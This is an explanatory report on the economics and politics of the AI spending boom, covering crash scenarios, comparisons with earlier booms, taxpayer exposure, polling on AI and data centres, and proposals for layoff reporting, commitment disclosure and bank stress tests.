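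Most of the direct loss would fall on the rich, because the wealthiest tenth of American households own nearly 90 percent of household-owned shares. People who own no shares would be hurt mainly by how shareholders responded to their losses.

### From share prices to everyone's income

When shareholders spend some of their gains, other people earn that money. On Econbrowser, Menzie Chinn estimates what would happen if the gains merely stopped. Household wealth grew by 5 percent after inflation in 2025, and consumption grew by 2 percent. If rising wealth accounts for half of that consumption growth, as the research he cites suggests, it added 1 percentage point, which would be lost if wealth stayed flat. Because consumption is a little over two thirds of GDP, GDP growth would fall by about two thirds of a percentage point.

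Chinn calculated that a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 between June and December 2026, well short of a crash, would keep wealth flat for the year.

His estimate depends on how much people spend out of new wealth. American households had about $170 trillion at the end of 2024, so a 5 percent gain was about $8.5 trillion. One percent of consumption is about $210 billion, so he is assuming that people spend about 2.5 cents of each extra dollar. If they spend 1.5 cents, the figure Knightley of ING uses, flat wealth would take only about 0.4 percentage points off GDP growth.

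A crash would do more damage. If shares are a third of household wealth and fall by 30 percent, total wealth falls by 10 percent instead of rising by 5. By Chinn's method, that 15-point difference cuts consumption growth by 3 percentage points and GDP growth by 2. The IMF forecasts US growth of 2.3 percent in 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*), so the economy would barely grow. Restaurants and shops would then lay off workers, including people who had never owned shares.

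That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because spending reacts slowly and the Federal Reserve would cut interest rates. In 2022 the S&P 500 fell by 19 percent and consumer spending still grew, though households had unusually large savings left from the pandemic. Furman's model also gives a much smaller effect, about half a percentage point.

### What the official warnings amount to

The IMF, the BIS, the Bank of England, the ECB and the Federal Reserve have all warned about AI finance in 2026, but none of them predicts a crash. In its central forecast, the IMF assumes the boom in demand for AI will moderate and expects world growth to rise from 3.1 percent in 2026 to 3.4 percent in 2027. When the Federal Reserve asked market participants what could go wrong, they mentioned AI more often than anything else, but thought cyberattacks and government debt could have the worst consequences.

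Officials worry mostly about one loss leading to another. The Bank of England argues in its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that AI financing has become so complex and circular that trouble is increasingly likely to spread. In its July report, it had already noted a substantial rise in borrowing to buy shares. An investor who buys $100 of shares with $50 of borrowed money loses 40 percent of their own money if the shares fall by 20 percent. To repay the loan, they may have to sell government bonds or other assets unrelated to AI.

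In one week of November 2026, companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion of market value. Dow Jones reports that some hedge funds made the fall worse by selling to reduce their debts, but that other markets hardly reacted and prices partly recovered. This is mildly reassuring, though it was a small test, because a fall that reverses within days puts little pressure on lenders.

Optimists reply that the largest spenders are profitable, so their shareholders would absorb most of the loss. If Alphabet wasted $100 billion on servers, it would report a terrible year but could still pay its lenders. Heaton made this point about the technology giants' cash in 2025, and the Federal Reserve agrees that strong cash flow limited their need to borrow, at least until 2026. The companies now have less cash to spare but could still support a lot of debt.

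The hyperscalers' profits protect the people who lend to them, but offer less protection to the companies around them. OpenAI's income covers less than half of its costs, and the BIS points out that many of the contractors that build data centres have weak finances. These contractors could fail if Alphabet and Amazon stopped building, even if stopping was sensible. The hyperscalers' profits would not protect an electrician whose employer depends on their next order.

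### Who lost in earlier booms

The canal, railway, electrification and dotcom booms all ended in recessions, according to the BIS. The harm varied enormously, and the usefulness of each technology doesn't explain why.

| Boom | Who lost | Did lenders fail? | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | Mostly shareholders | Some banks, partly for other reasons | About 6,000 miles of track |
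| American railways, 1873 | Bondholders, depositors, workers | Yes, including a leading bank | A national network |
| Telecoms, late 1990s | Shareholders, bondholders, about half a million telecoms workers | No large American bank | Fibre-optic cable |
| American housing, 2008 | Homeowners, banks, workers, taxpayers | Yes, hundreds of banks | Houses, many of them empty for years |

During Britain's railway boom, companies raised most of their money from shareholders, whose shares later lost about two thirds of their value. Railways in the American boom relied more on bonds. In September 1873 the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed because it could not sell enough bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway. The New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days, 89 of the country's 364 railways went bankrupt, and a long depression followed.

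The Nasdaq's fall from 2000 to 2002 wiped out about $5 trillion, but the recession was mild. In April 2008 the IMF estimated the losses from the American mortgage crisis at $945 billion, less than a fifth as much, yet unemployment reached 10 percent. Shareholders who lose money become poorer, but they don't owe it to anyone. By contrast, some investment banks in 2008 had only about $1 of their own money for every $30 of assets. A fall of little more than 3 percent in the value of those assets could ruin them, and nobody knew which bank would fail next.

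The AI boom looks most like the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026) reports that the ECB makes a similar comparison. Telecoms companies also borrowed heavily, and equipment makers such as Lucent lent their customers money to buy their equipment. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, and their lenders lost billions. But the biggest telecoms borrowers had no business like Google's search engine to support them. If AI companies keep replacing cash with debt, their advantage over the telecoms companies will shrink every year.

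### Why chips leave less behind

Most of the cost of a fibre-optic network is digging the trench. The glass lasts for decades, and its owner can greatly increase its capacity by changing the equipment at each end. Most of the fibre laid in the late 1990s carried no traffic in 2001, but it was still nearly as good as new when online video arrived a few years later. People who had lost nothing in the crash got cheap internet connections as a result.

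AI chips become outdated too quickly to be saved for later use. Suppose an old server uses $20,000 of electricity a year, and a new one does the same work for $15,000 a year, including electricity and a share of its purchase price. Buying the new server would then be cheaper than running the old one, even if the old one were free. A bust would make computing very cheap for a few years, which would help universities and new companies, but by the early 2030s most of the chips bought in 2026 would be of little use.

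About a third of the spending would last longer. Buildings, cooling systems and grid connections can serve several generations of chips, and a new power station can supply anyone. Trained AI models also remain if the company that made them fails, and copying them costs almost nothing. Models go out of date too, but researchers can use what they learned from one to build the next.

### Whether taxpayers would have to pay

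The argument over a government rescue began on 5 November 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said at a conference that a federal "backstop" could help finance AI chips. A *backstop* is a promise to cover losses if a borrower can't pay. She withdrew the remark the same day, saying OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. Sam Altman wrote that the company did not want government guarantees for its data centres and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI", because if one of the leading American companies failed, others would take its place.

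In an October 2025 letter, OpenAI had nevertheless asked the White House to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. On a $10 billion project, the credit would be worth $3.5 billion whether or not the project succeeded, so it could cost taxpayers more than a guarantee would.

A government loan guarantee exposes taxpayers to losses, even though they pay nothing unless the borrower defaults. If the government guaranteed a $10 billion loan and this lowered the interest rate from 9 to 5 percent, the borrower would save $400 million a year. With a 10 percent chance of default and half the money recovered, the expected cost to taxpayers would be $500 million. They would most likely pay nothing, but a default would cost them $5 billion, probably during a recession. The Department of Energy has already lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island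 that will supply power for Microsoft. That loan is fairly safe, since other customers would want the electricity if Microsoft did not.

Sacks's argument works if a single company fails because its rivals are better, but it is weaker if several fail together, which circular financing makes more likely. The government might then refuse to rescue any AI company but still support the markets where these companies borrow, as the Federal Reserve did in 2020 by buying corporate bonds. Investors who expect such help will lend now at interest rates that are too low for the risk. The IMF and the BIS would rather reduce the risk beforehand, for example by limiting how much banks can lend to AI companies and private-credit funds, and by making those funds disclose what they owe. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that governments with high debts are much less able than in the past to support their economies after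 a shock.

Taxpayers can lose money even when the government doesn't bail out any companies. As share prices fell, federal revenue from capital gains taxes dropped from about $127 billion in 2000 to $49 billion in 2002.

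## Public attention and the case for scrutiny

In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, written for the research centre AP-NORC, Labow (2026) reports that 64 percent of 2,140 American adults polled in September 2026 said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, while only 8 percent said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said too quickly. The question was about speed, so the answers don't show whether people were thinking of money, jobs or something else.

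In response to another question, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. (Linley Sanders is with the Associated Press and is not the senator.) Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told them he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate around the clock. People can have this kind of worry without knowing how much Amazon spends.

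### How much depends on the wording

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of randomly selected respondents. Four of them show how much the answer options offered affect the results.

| Survey in 2026 | Negative answer | Positive answer | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | More concerned than excited: 52% | More excited than concerned: 9% | 37% |
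| Bentley–Gallup, May | More harm than good: nearly 40% | More good than harm: 9% | Most of the rest |
| Annenberg, June–July | Negative impact on the country: 39% | Positive impact: 18% | 35% |
| Quinnipiac, March | More harm than good: 55% | More good than harm: 34% | 11% gave neither answer |

Negative answers outnumber positive ones in every survey, but by almost six to one in Pew's and by less than two to one in Quinnipiac's. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many people who choose a middle answer would choose the positive one if they had to pick a side. Headlines that quote only Pew's two extremes make the public sound more hostile than it is.

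Roser leaves out opt-in polls, which anyone can join, because their results can be very biased. In one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3 percent agreed.

Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the United States over the next 20 years. In June, 71 percent said fewer and 5 percent said more. In the Bentley–Gallup survey, nearly eight in ten expected fewer jobs within ten years, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. A higher figure for the shorter period is odd, but Pew let people say they were not sure, and 14 percent did, which may explain part of the gap.

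These answers are forecasts, and only about 3 percent of the workers in Dixon's survey said they had already lost a job to AI. The pessimism also extends well beyond the United States, whose companies do most of the spending. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports on a survey of 37 countries.

### Whether spending or layoffs cause the concern

Public concern about AI has not grown with investment, as it should have if the size of the investment worried people. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) sets out Pew's yearly results. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent the following summer, soon after ChatGPT came out. It was 51 percent in 2024 and 52 percent in 2026, although over those two years the four hyperscalers'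 annual spending nearly tripled and employers began to blame AI for layoffs in large numbers.

The flat total hides opposite movements by age.

| More concerned than excited | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 39% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 47% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 56% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 59% | 59% |

Concern rose most among the people having the most trouble finding office jobs, so jobs are a plausible cause. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce employment also rose, from 61 to 73 percent. But 50- to 64-year-olds became slightly more likely to expect job losses while becoming less concerned about AI overall. Young people also have other complaints, such as that AI makes creativity and human connection harder to come by. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) says alarming headlines are "clearly influencing the bad vibes", which may be true, but it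 doesn't test the claim.

Experiments can separate causes better because researchers randomly assign who gets which information. Before ChatGPT, the political scientist Baobao Zhang told some American workers how automation was affecting jobs. Those workers came to see automation as a bigger threat, but their views on welfare, trade and immigration did not change. In 2024 she and Anil Menon ran an experiment with about 2,400 adults, telling some of them that experts expected human-level AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060. This made people a little more anxious about jobs but hardly changed their support for retraining or a basic income.

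So news about job losses can raise concern, at least during a survey, without changing what people want the government to do. Neither researcher told participants how much the industry spends, and there is little evidence that spending itself alarms people. Pollsters could test this directly and cheaply by telling half of a sample about the hyperscalers' $720 billion, telling the other half only what the technology does, and asking both halves whether Congress should investigate.

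### What people dislike about data centres

Opinion about data centres has moved much faster than opinion about AI. The news site Heatmap asked registered voters four times in a year whether they would support or oppose a data centre in their area. In August 2025 about 43 percent were in support and 42 percent were opposed, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). By August 2026 three-quarters were opposed.

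The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) shows that people's views on local data centres are largely separate from their views on AI. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49 to 61 percent in about four months, while expectations of AI's effect on the country stayed the same. Among people who use AI often, 29 percent expect a negative effect, compared with 54 percent of people who never use it. Yet the two groups oppose local data centres at similar rates, 60 and 64 percent.

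Question wording also affects the results. In March 2026, Gallup found 71 percent opposed to data centres, at about the time Annenberg found 49 percent. Annenberg lets people say that they neither support nor oppose a data centre, and a quarter or more of them do. Gallup used the same wording as in its question about nuclear power plants, which 53 percent would oppose in their area. Gallup's *Americans oppose AI data centers in their area* (2026) reports that opposition to nuclear plants has never passed 63 percent since Gallup began asking in 2001.

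Semafor's *Data centers are wildly unpopular, poll shows* reports that when Gallup asked opponents of data centers for their reasons, half mentioned water, energy or other resources, 22 percent the quality of life, and one in five higher costs. These are objections to what is being built nearby, not to the size of the investment or the risk of a crash.

It is harder to say how much electricity bills matter. In a poll for Politico, 37 percent supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23 percent if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill and to 12 percent if it would add $50, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. Support fell 14 points with the first $5 and only 11 more with the next $45, so many people seem to object to any increase in their bills. If the pollsters asked the same people all three versions,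 though, some may have given the answer that seemed expected.

Stephen Ansolabehere, a Harvard political scientist, came to a different conclusion from a survey of 1,000 Americans in November 2025. People who expected lower bills were 36 percentage points more likely to support a data centre than people who expected higher ones, but that gap shrank by about half once he allowed for their views on pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as anything else, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026). But "quality of life" is so broad that it may partly restate people's support or opposition, since someone who already dislikes a project will naturally say it would make the area worse. The survey also came before most of the swing in opinion.

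### The 2026 midterms

In November 2026 voters supported limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), though one of the 41, in Kansas, was actually about battery storage. People in the places that held these votes were presumably already angry, so the result doesn't show how American towns in general would vote. It does show that many voters who were paying attention to data centres already wanted to restrict them.

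The evidence from candidates' races is weaker. Over half of voters told exit pollsters that data centres were a major factor in their vote, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). In an NBC poll before the election, only 3 percent called them the country's most important issue. These results are compatible because a voter can have several major factors but only one top issue. Most Republican voters opposed a data centre in their area but still voted Republican.

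PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. But Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that Democrats did well nearly everywhere, and that those who mentioned data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, which left Democrats little to attack. Alternatively, Democrats may have used the issue mainly in districts that were hard to win.

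Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records that favoured AI. Showing that those records hurt them would require knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records. If that share was also close to 87 percent, the finding is not evidence that favouring AI made Republicans more likely to lose.

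### The "either way" argument

Many writers argue that people should pay attention to AI whatever their opinion of it, because workers will lose their jobs if it succeeds and the economy will suffer if it fails. Vanity Fair called this a "double bind" in November 2025. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists similarly claimed that all of society will bear the costs of the AI bubble however it ends.

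In this argument, saying that AI "works" can mean that it replaces people or that its owners earn their money back. Treating these as separate questions gives four possible outcomes.

| | Few workers replaced | Many workers replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Investment pays off in time | Customers produce more and pay for AI out of the gain | Workers lose |
| Investment does not pay off in time | Investors lose, and perhaps many others | Workers and investors both lose |

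The top left outcome is the way out of the double bind. Thompson discusses a version of it with the journalist Josh Tyrangiel, in which AI becomes a tool for office workers, much as the spreadsheet did. Thompson notes that inventions usually spread slowly. Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, but it took until the 1940s for half of American households to have one.

Such slow adoption would protect workers, but it would be terrible for anyone who had bought chips that last six years. If AI spread as slowly as the telephone did, it would land in the bottom left of the table. This is why Scherer thinks a crash is likely even if AI eventually transforms the economy. The mild outcome therefore requires AI to raise revenue quickly and replace workers slowly. That could happen if customers find many new uses for AI, but there is no reason to treat it as the normal case.

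The bottom left can be mild too. If the hyperscalers cut back over several years and their shareholders absorb the losses, the worst result might be a few bad annual reports.

Workers and investors can also lose together, and Tyrangiel describes one way this could happen. Chief executives told him they liked their staff and would rather take their time with AI, but Wall Street wanted results now, and cutting jobs is the fastest way to show them. Companies might then dismiss people before the software is ready. If the software disappoints, AI suppliers lose their customers and the dismissed workers still have no jobs.

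Harm is likely in several of the outcomes but certain in none, and scrutiny can be justified without certainty. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a crash that costs 1 percent of GDP, or about $300 billion. The expected loss is $30 billion, so reporting rules that cost $100 million would pay for themselves if they reduced it by a third of 1 percent. These figures are invented, and the rules would reduce the loss only if somebody acted on what the reports revealed. But the example shows why a person who thinks the mild outcome is most likely can still want scrutiny.

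A more awkward objection is that the same argument could be made about almost any large industry. If house prices rise, for example, young people can't afford to buy, and if they fall, owners lose their savings. By this reasoning every large industry deserves scrutiny, so the argument doesn't show why AI deserves more of it than housing.

The best argument for scrutinising the AI industry is that most big industries are already scrutinised. Bank supervisors inspect lenders, and drug companies have to test their products before they sell them. After the oil embargo in the 1970s, Congress realised how much it depended on oil companies for figures about oil. It set up an agency, now the Energy Information Administration, which collects those figures independently but does not control how much companies drill.

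AI also differs from housing in how fast it is growing and how little outsiders know about it. The four companies' spending rose by 84 percent in a year, much of their committed spending is hard to cancel, and nobody knows how many jobs employers have left unfilled because of AI. These are better reasons for special attention than size alone.

### Objections to following the money

AI spending is easy to measure because companies report it every quarter, and reporters can compare it with the cost of the Moon landing. Other effects of AI have no comparable figure, and some of them worry people more. Of the 13 areas that the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about, Americans were most pessimistic about privacy and data security, where 69 percent expected a negative effect and 6 percent a positive one. Children's online safety ranked second and jobs third.

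A cheap AI system can do more harm than an expensive one. In the 2010s the Dutch tax authority used software to help pick out suspicious claims for childcare benefits. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and drove many into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. The software would barely have shown up in a table of capital spending, so anyone looking for danger only in large budgets would have missed it.

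Critics can also end up promoting the companies they criticise. The historian Lee Vinsel calls this "criti-hype", meaning criticism that takes a company's boasts as fact and then worries about them. A company that announces a $500 billion project wants the number to impress people, and a critic who repeats it with alarm spreads the same message. Scherer makes the same complaint about politicians, arguing that once they accept that a transformation is imminent, they can only discuss how to prepare for it, and the industry sets the terms of debate.

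This objection is strongest against premise 2, which treats the spending as proof of importance, and much weaker against people who check the figures. Audited accounts are among the few things AI companies publish that they can't freely embellish, because investors can sue over false ones. Using those accounts to distinguish signed contracts from press releases counters the companies' publicity. Scherer himself relies on spending figures to make his case about a bubble.

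Polls offer a little evidence that attention to money does not crowd out other concerns about AI. While opposition to data centres soared in early 2026, the share of Americans who said the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68 percent. Legislators have less time than the public, though, and a committee that spends its spring on electricity prices may not get to software that detects benefit fraud.

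Tracking AI spending is therefore useful for studying debts, bills and jobs, but it is a poor way to rank AI's dangers. For debts and jobs, the main problem is a lack of information. Anyone can see a data centre being built, but not who would lose money if it stood empty or which vacancies an employer decided not to fill.

### Asking employers about layoffs

In March 2025, New York became the first state to ask employers whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to large layoffs. Employers answer on the advance notice they must file with the state, and those who answer yes must specify the technology, such as AI or robots.

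In roughly the first year, about 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, filed notices, and none ticked the box. Yet employers across the country publicly blamed AI for 54,836 job cuts in 2025. The public claims may have been AI washing, or employers may have been willing to mention AI to investors but not to a labour department. The notices can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because they rely on what employers choose to report.

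The question places almost no burden on employers, which may be why it has met little organised resistance. It would be more useful if it covered which tasks the software had taken over and when the employer began using it. Even then, it would miss small layoffs and jobs that employers left vacant.

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would go further, requiring public companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired and retrained because of AI, and how many positions they had left unfilled because of it. The department would publish the results and could extend the rule to some private companies.

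The figure for unfilled positions would be the most valuable, since no existing source provides it, but also the least reliable. Suppose 100 people leave a department and the manager replaces only 50, partly because of AI, partly because sales are flat and partly because the budget went on new offices. An honest manager could attribute any number of the unfilled positions to AI, from zero to 50. Employers can fairly object that the law would make them report a guess as a precise number, which newspapers could then use to rank them.

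The direct cost would be modest. If each of about 4,000 public companies spent 40 hours a quarter on the report at $100 an hour, the total would be $64 million a year. The bill went to the Senate committee that deals with labour. If Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

A confidential survey might get more honest answers for less money. The Census Bureau already surveys a sample of about 1.2 million businesses about how they are doing, and has asked them whether AI has changed how many people they employ. The law forbids the bureau to reveal what any one company said, so an employer can't use its answer to impress investors and needn't worry about how a union would react. But nobody can use the answers to hold a particular company to account.

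### Making companies disclose more about their commitments and chips

If two companies have each promised to pay $100 billion, one that owes $80 billion next year is in far more danger if AI revenue disappoints than one that owes $10 billion a year for ten years. Until 2021, American companies had to publish a table of their debts, leases and purchase commitments that showed how much fell due within one year, three years, five years and later. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, dropped the requirement because most of the information was already elsewhere in the accounts.

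Restoring the table would cost companies little, because they need the figures for their own planning. An improved version would separate chips and data centres from unrelated purchases such as video rights, and include guarantees for other companies' buildings. The SEC is unlikely to restore it for now, because Paul Atkins, who became chairman in 2025, wants fewer disclosure requirements for companies.

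Outsiders also know little about how long chips last. In January 2025 Amazon cut its estimate of the useful life of some servers from six years to five, citing the speed of progress in AI. In the same month Meta raised its estimate to five and a half years, which reduced its depreciation for 2025 by almost $3 billion. The two companies may use their servers differently, but shareholders cannot check this from the accounts.

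It would help if each company published a short table of what it paid for servers each year and how much of that equipment is still running. If a company bought $10 billion of servers in 2023 and had retired $4 billion of them by 2026, an assumed six-year life would look optimistic. Companies would object that rivals could use the table to work out their capacity, and that chipmakers could guess when the companies would next need to buy.

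The board that writes American accounting rules will require companies to split their main categories of expense into pay, depreciation and a few other items. The rule is due to apply to financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, so most companies will publish their first full figures in early 2028. Readers could then see whether a company's pay bill is falling in the same parts of the business where depreciation is rising, which would be useful evidence about layoffs that help to pay for AI.

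### An AI line in the national accounts

Separate figures for AI in the national accounts would narrow the disagreement over how much AI adds to growth, especially how much of the growth in software is due to AI.

The United Nations adopted a new international standard for national accounts in March 2025. The standard recommends that countries show AI separately within software. Most countries plan to switch to it around 2029 or 2030, when the chips that companies bought in 2026 will be nearly worn out. The recommendation covers only software, so servers and buildings would need separate lines.

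Hardly anyone opposes the idea. The obstacles are money and definitions. Statisticians would have to ask thousands of businesses new questions, and many could not answer them because, for example, a bank may use the same server for a chatbot in the morning and payroll at night. The BEA could publish a rough estimate sooner as a supplementary table outside the official GDP figures, so a mistake would not distort them.

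### Testing lenders against an AI bust

In a stress test, a regulator describes an imaginary disaster and calculates how much each bank would lose. The Federal Reserve does this every year for the largest American banks, usually assuming a deep recession and a fall in share and property prices.

An AI bust could hurt a bank in ways that such a scenario doesn't capture. Suppose a bank has lent $4 billion to a data centre developer, $3 billion to a private-credit fund and $3 billion to an electricity company. The loans look well spread. But if the developer's only tenant is an AI lab, the fund has lent to that lab's suppliers, and the electricity company built a power station for the same site, the lab's failure would hurt all three borrowers. A useful test would start with the failure of a particular kind of customer and trace the resulting losses.

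Much of the lending comes from funds that the Federal Reserve doesn't test. The Bank of England has gone furthest in trying to include such funds in its tests. In December 2025 it began an exercise in which large private-equity and private-credit firms, as well as banks, work out how they would respond to a severe global downturn. It plans to publish the final findings in early 2027. The firms take part voluntarily, and the scenario is not specifically about AI.

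American banks would probably resist a new test, since a bad result can force them to hold more capital and pay smaller dividends. Their trade groups sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024 over the secrecy of its models and scenarios. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish both and invite comments before each test. An AI scenario would then face months of objections from the banks being tested. The Federal Reserve could avoid most of those objections by running the scenario as a separate exercise that reveals the losses but does not affect how much capital a bank must hold.
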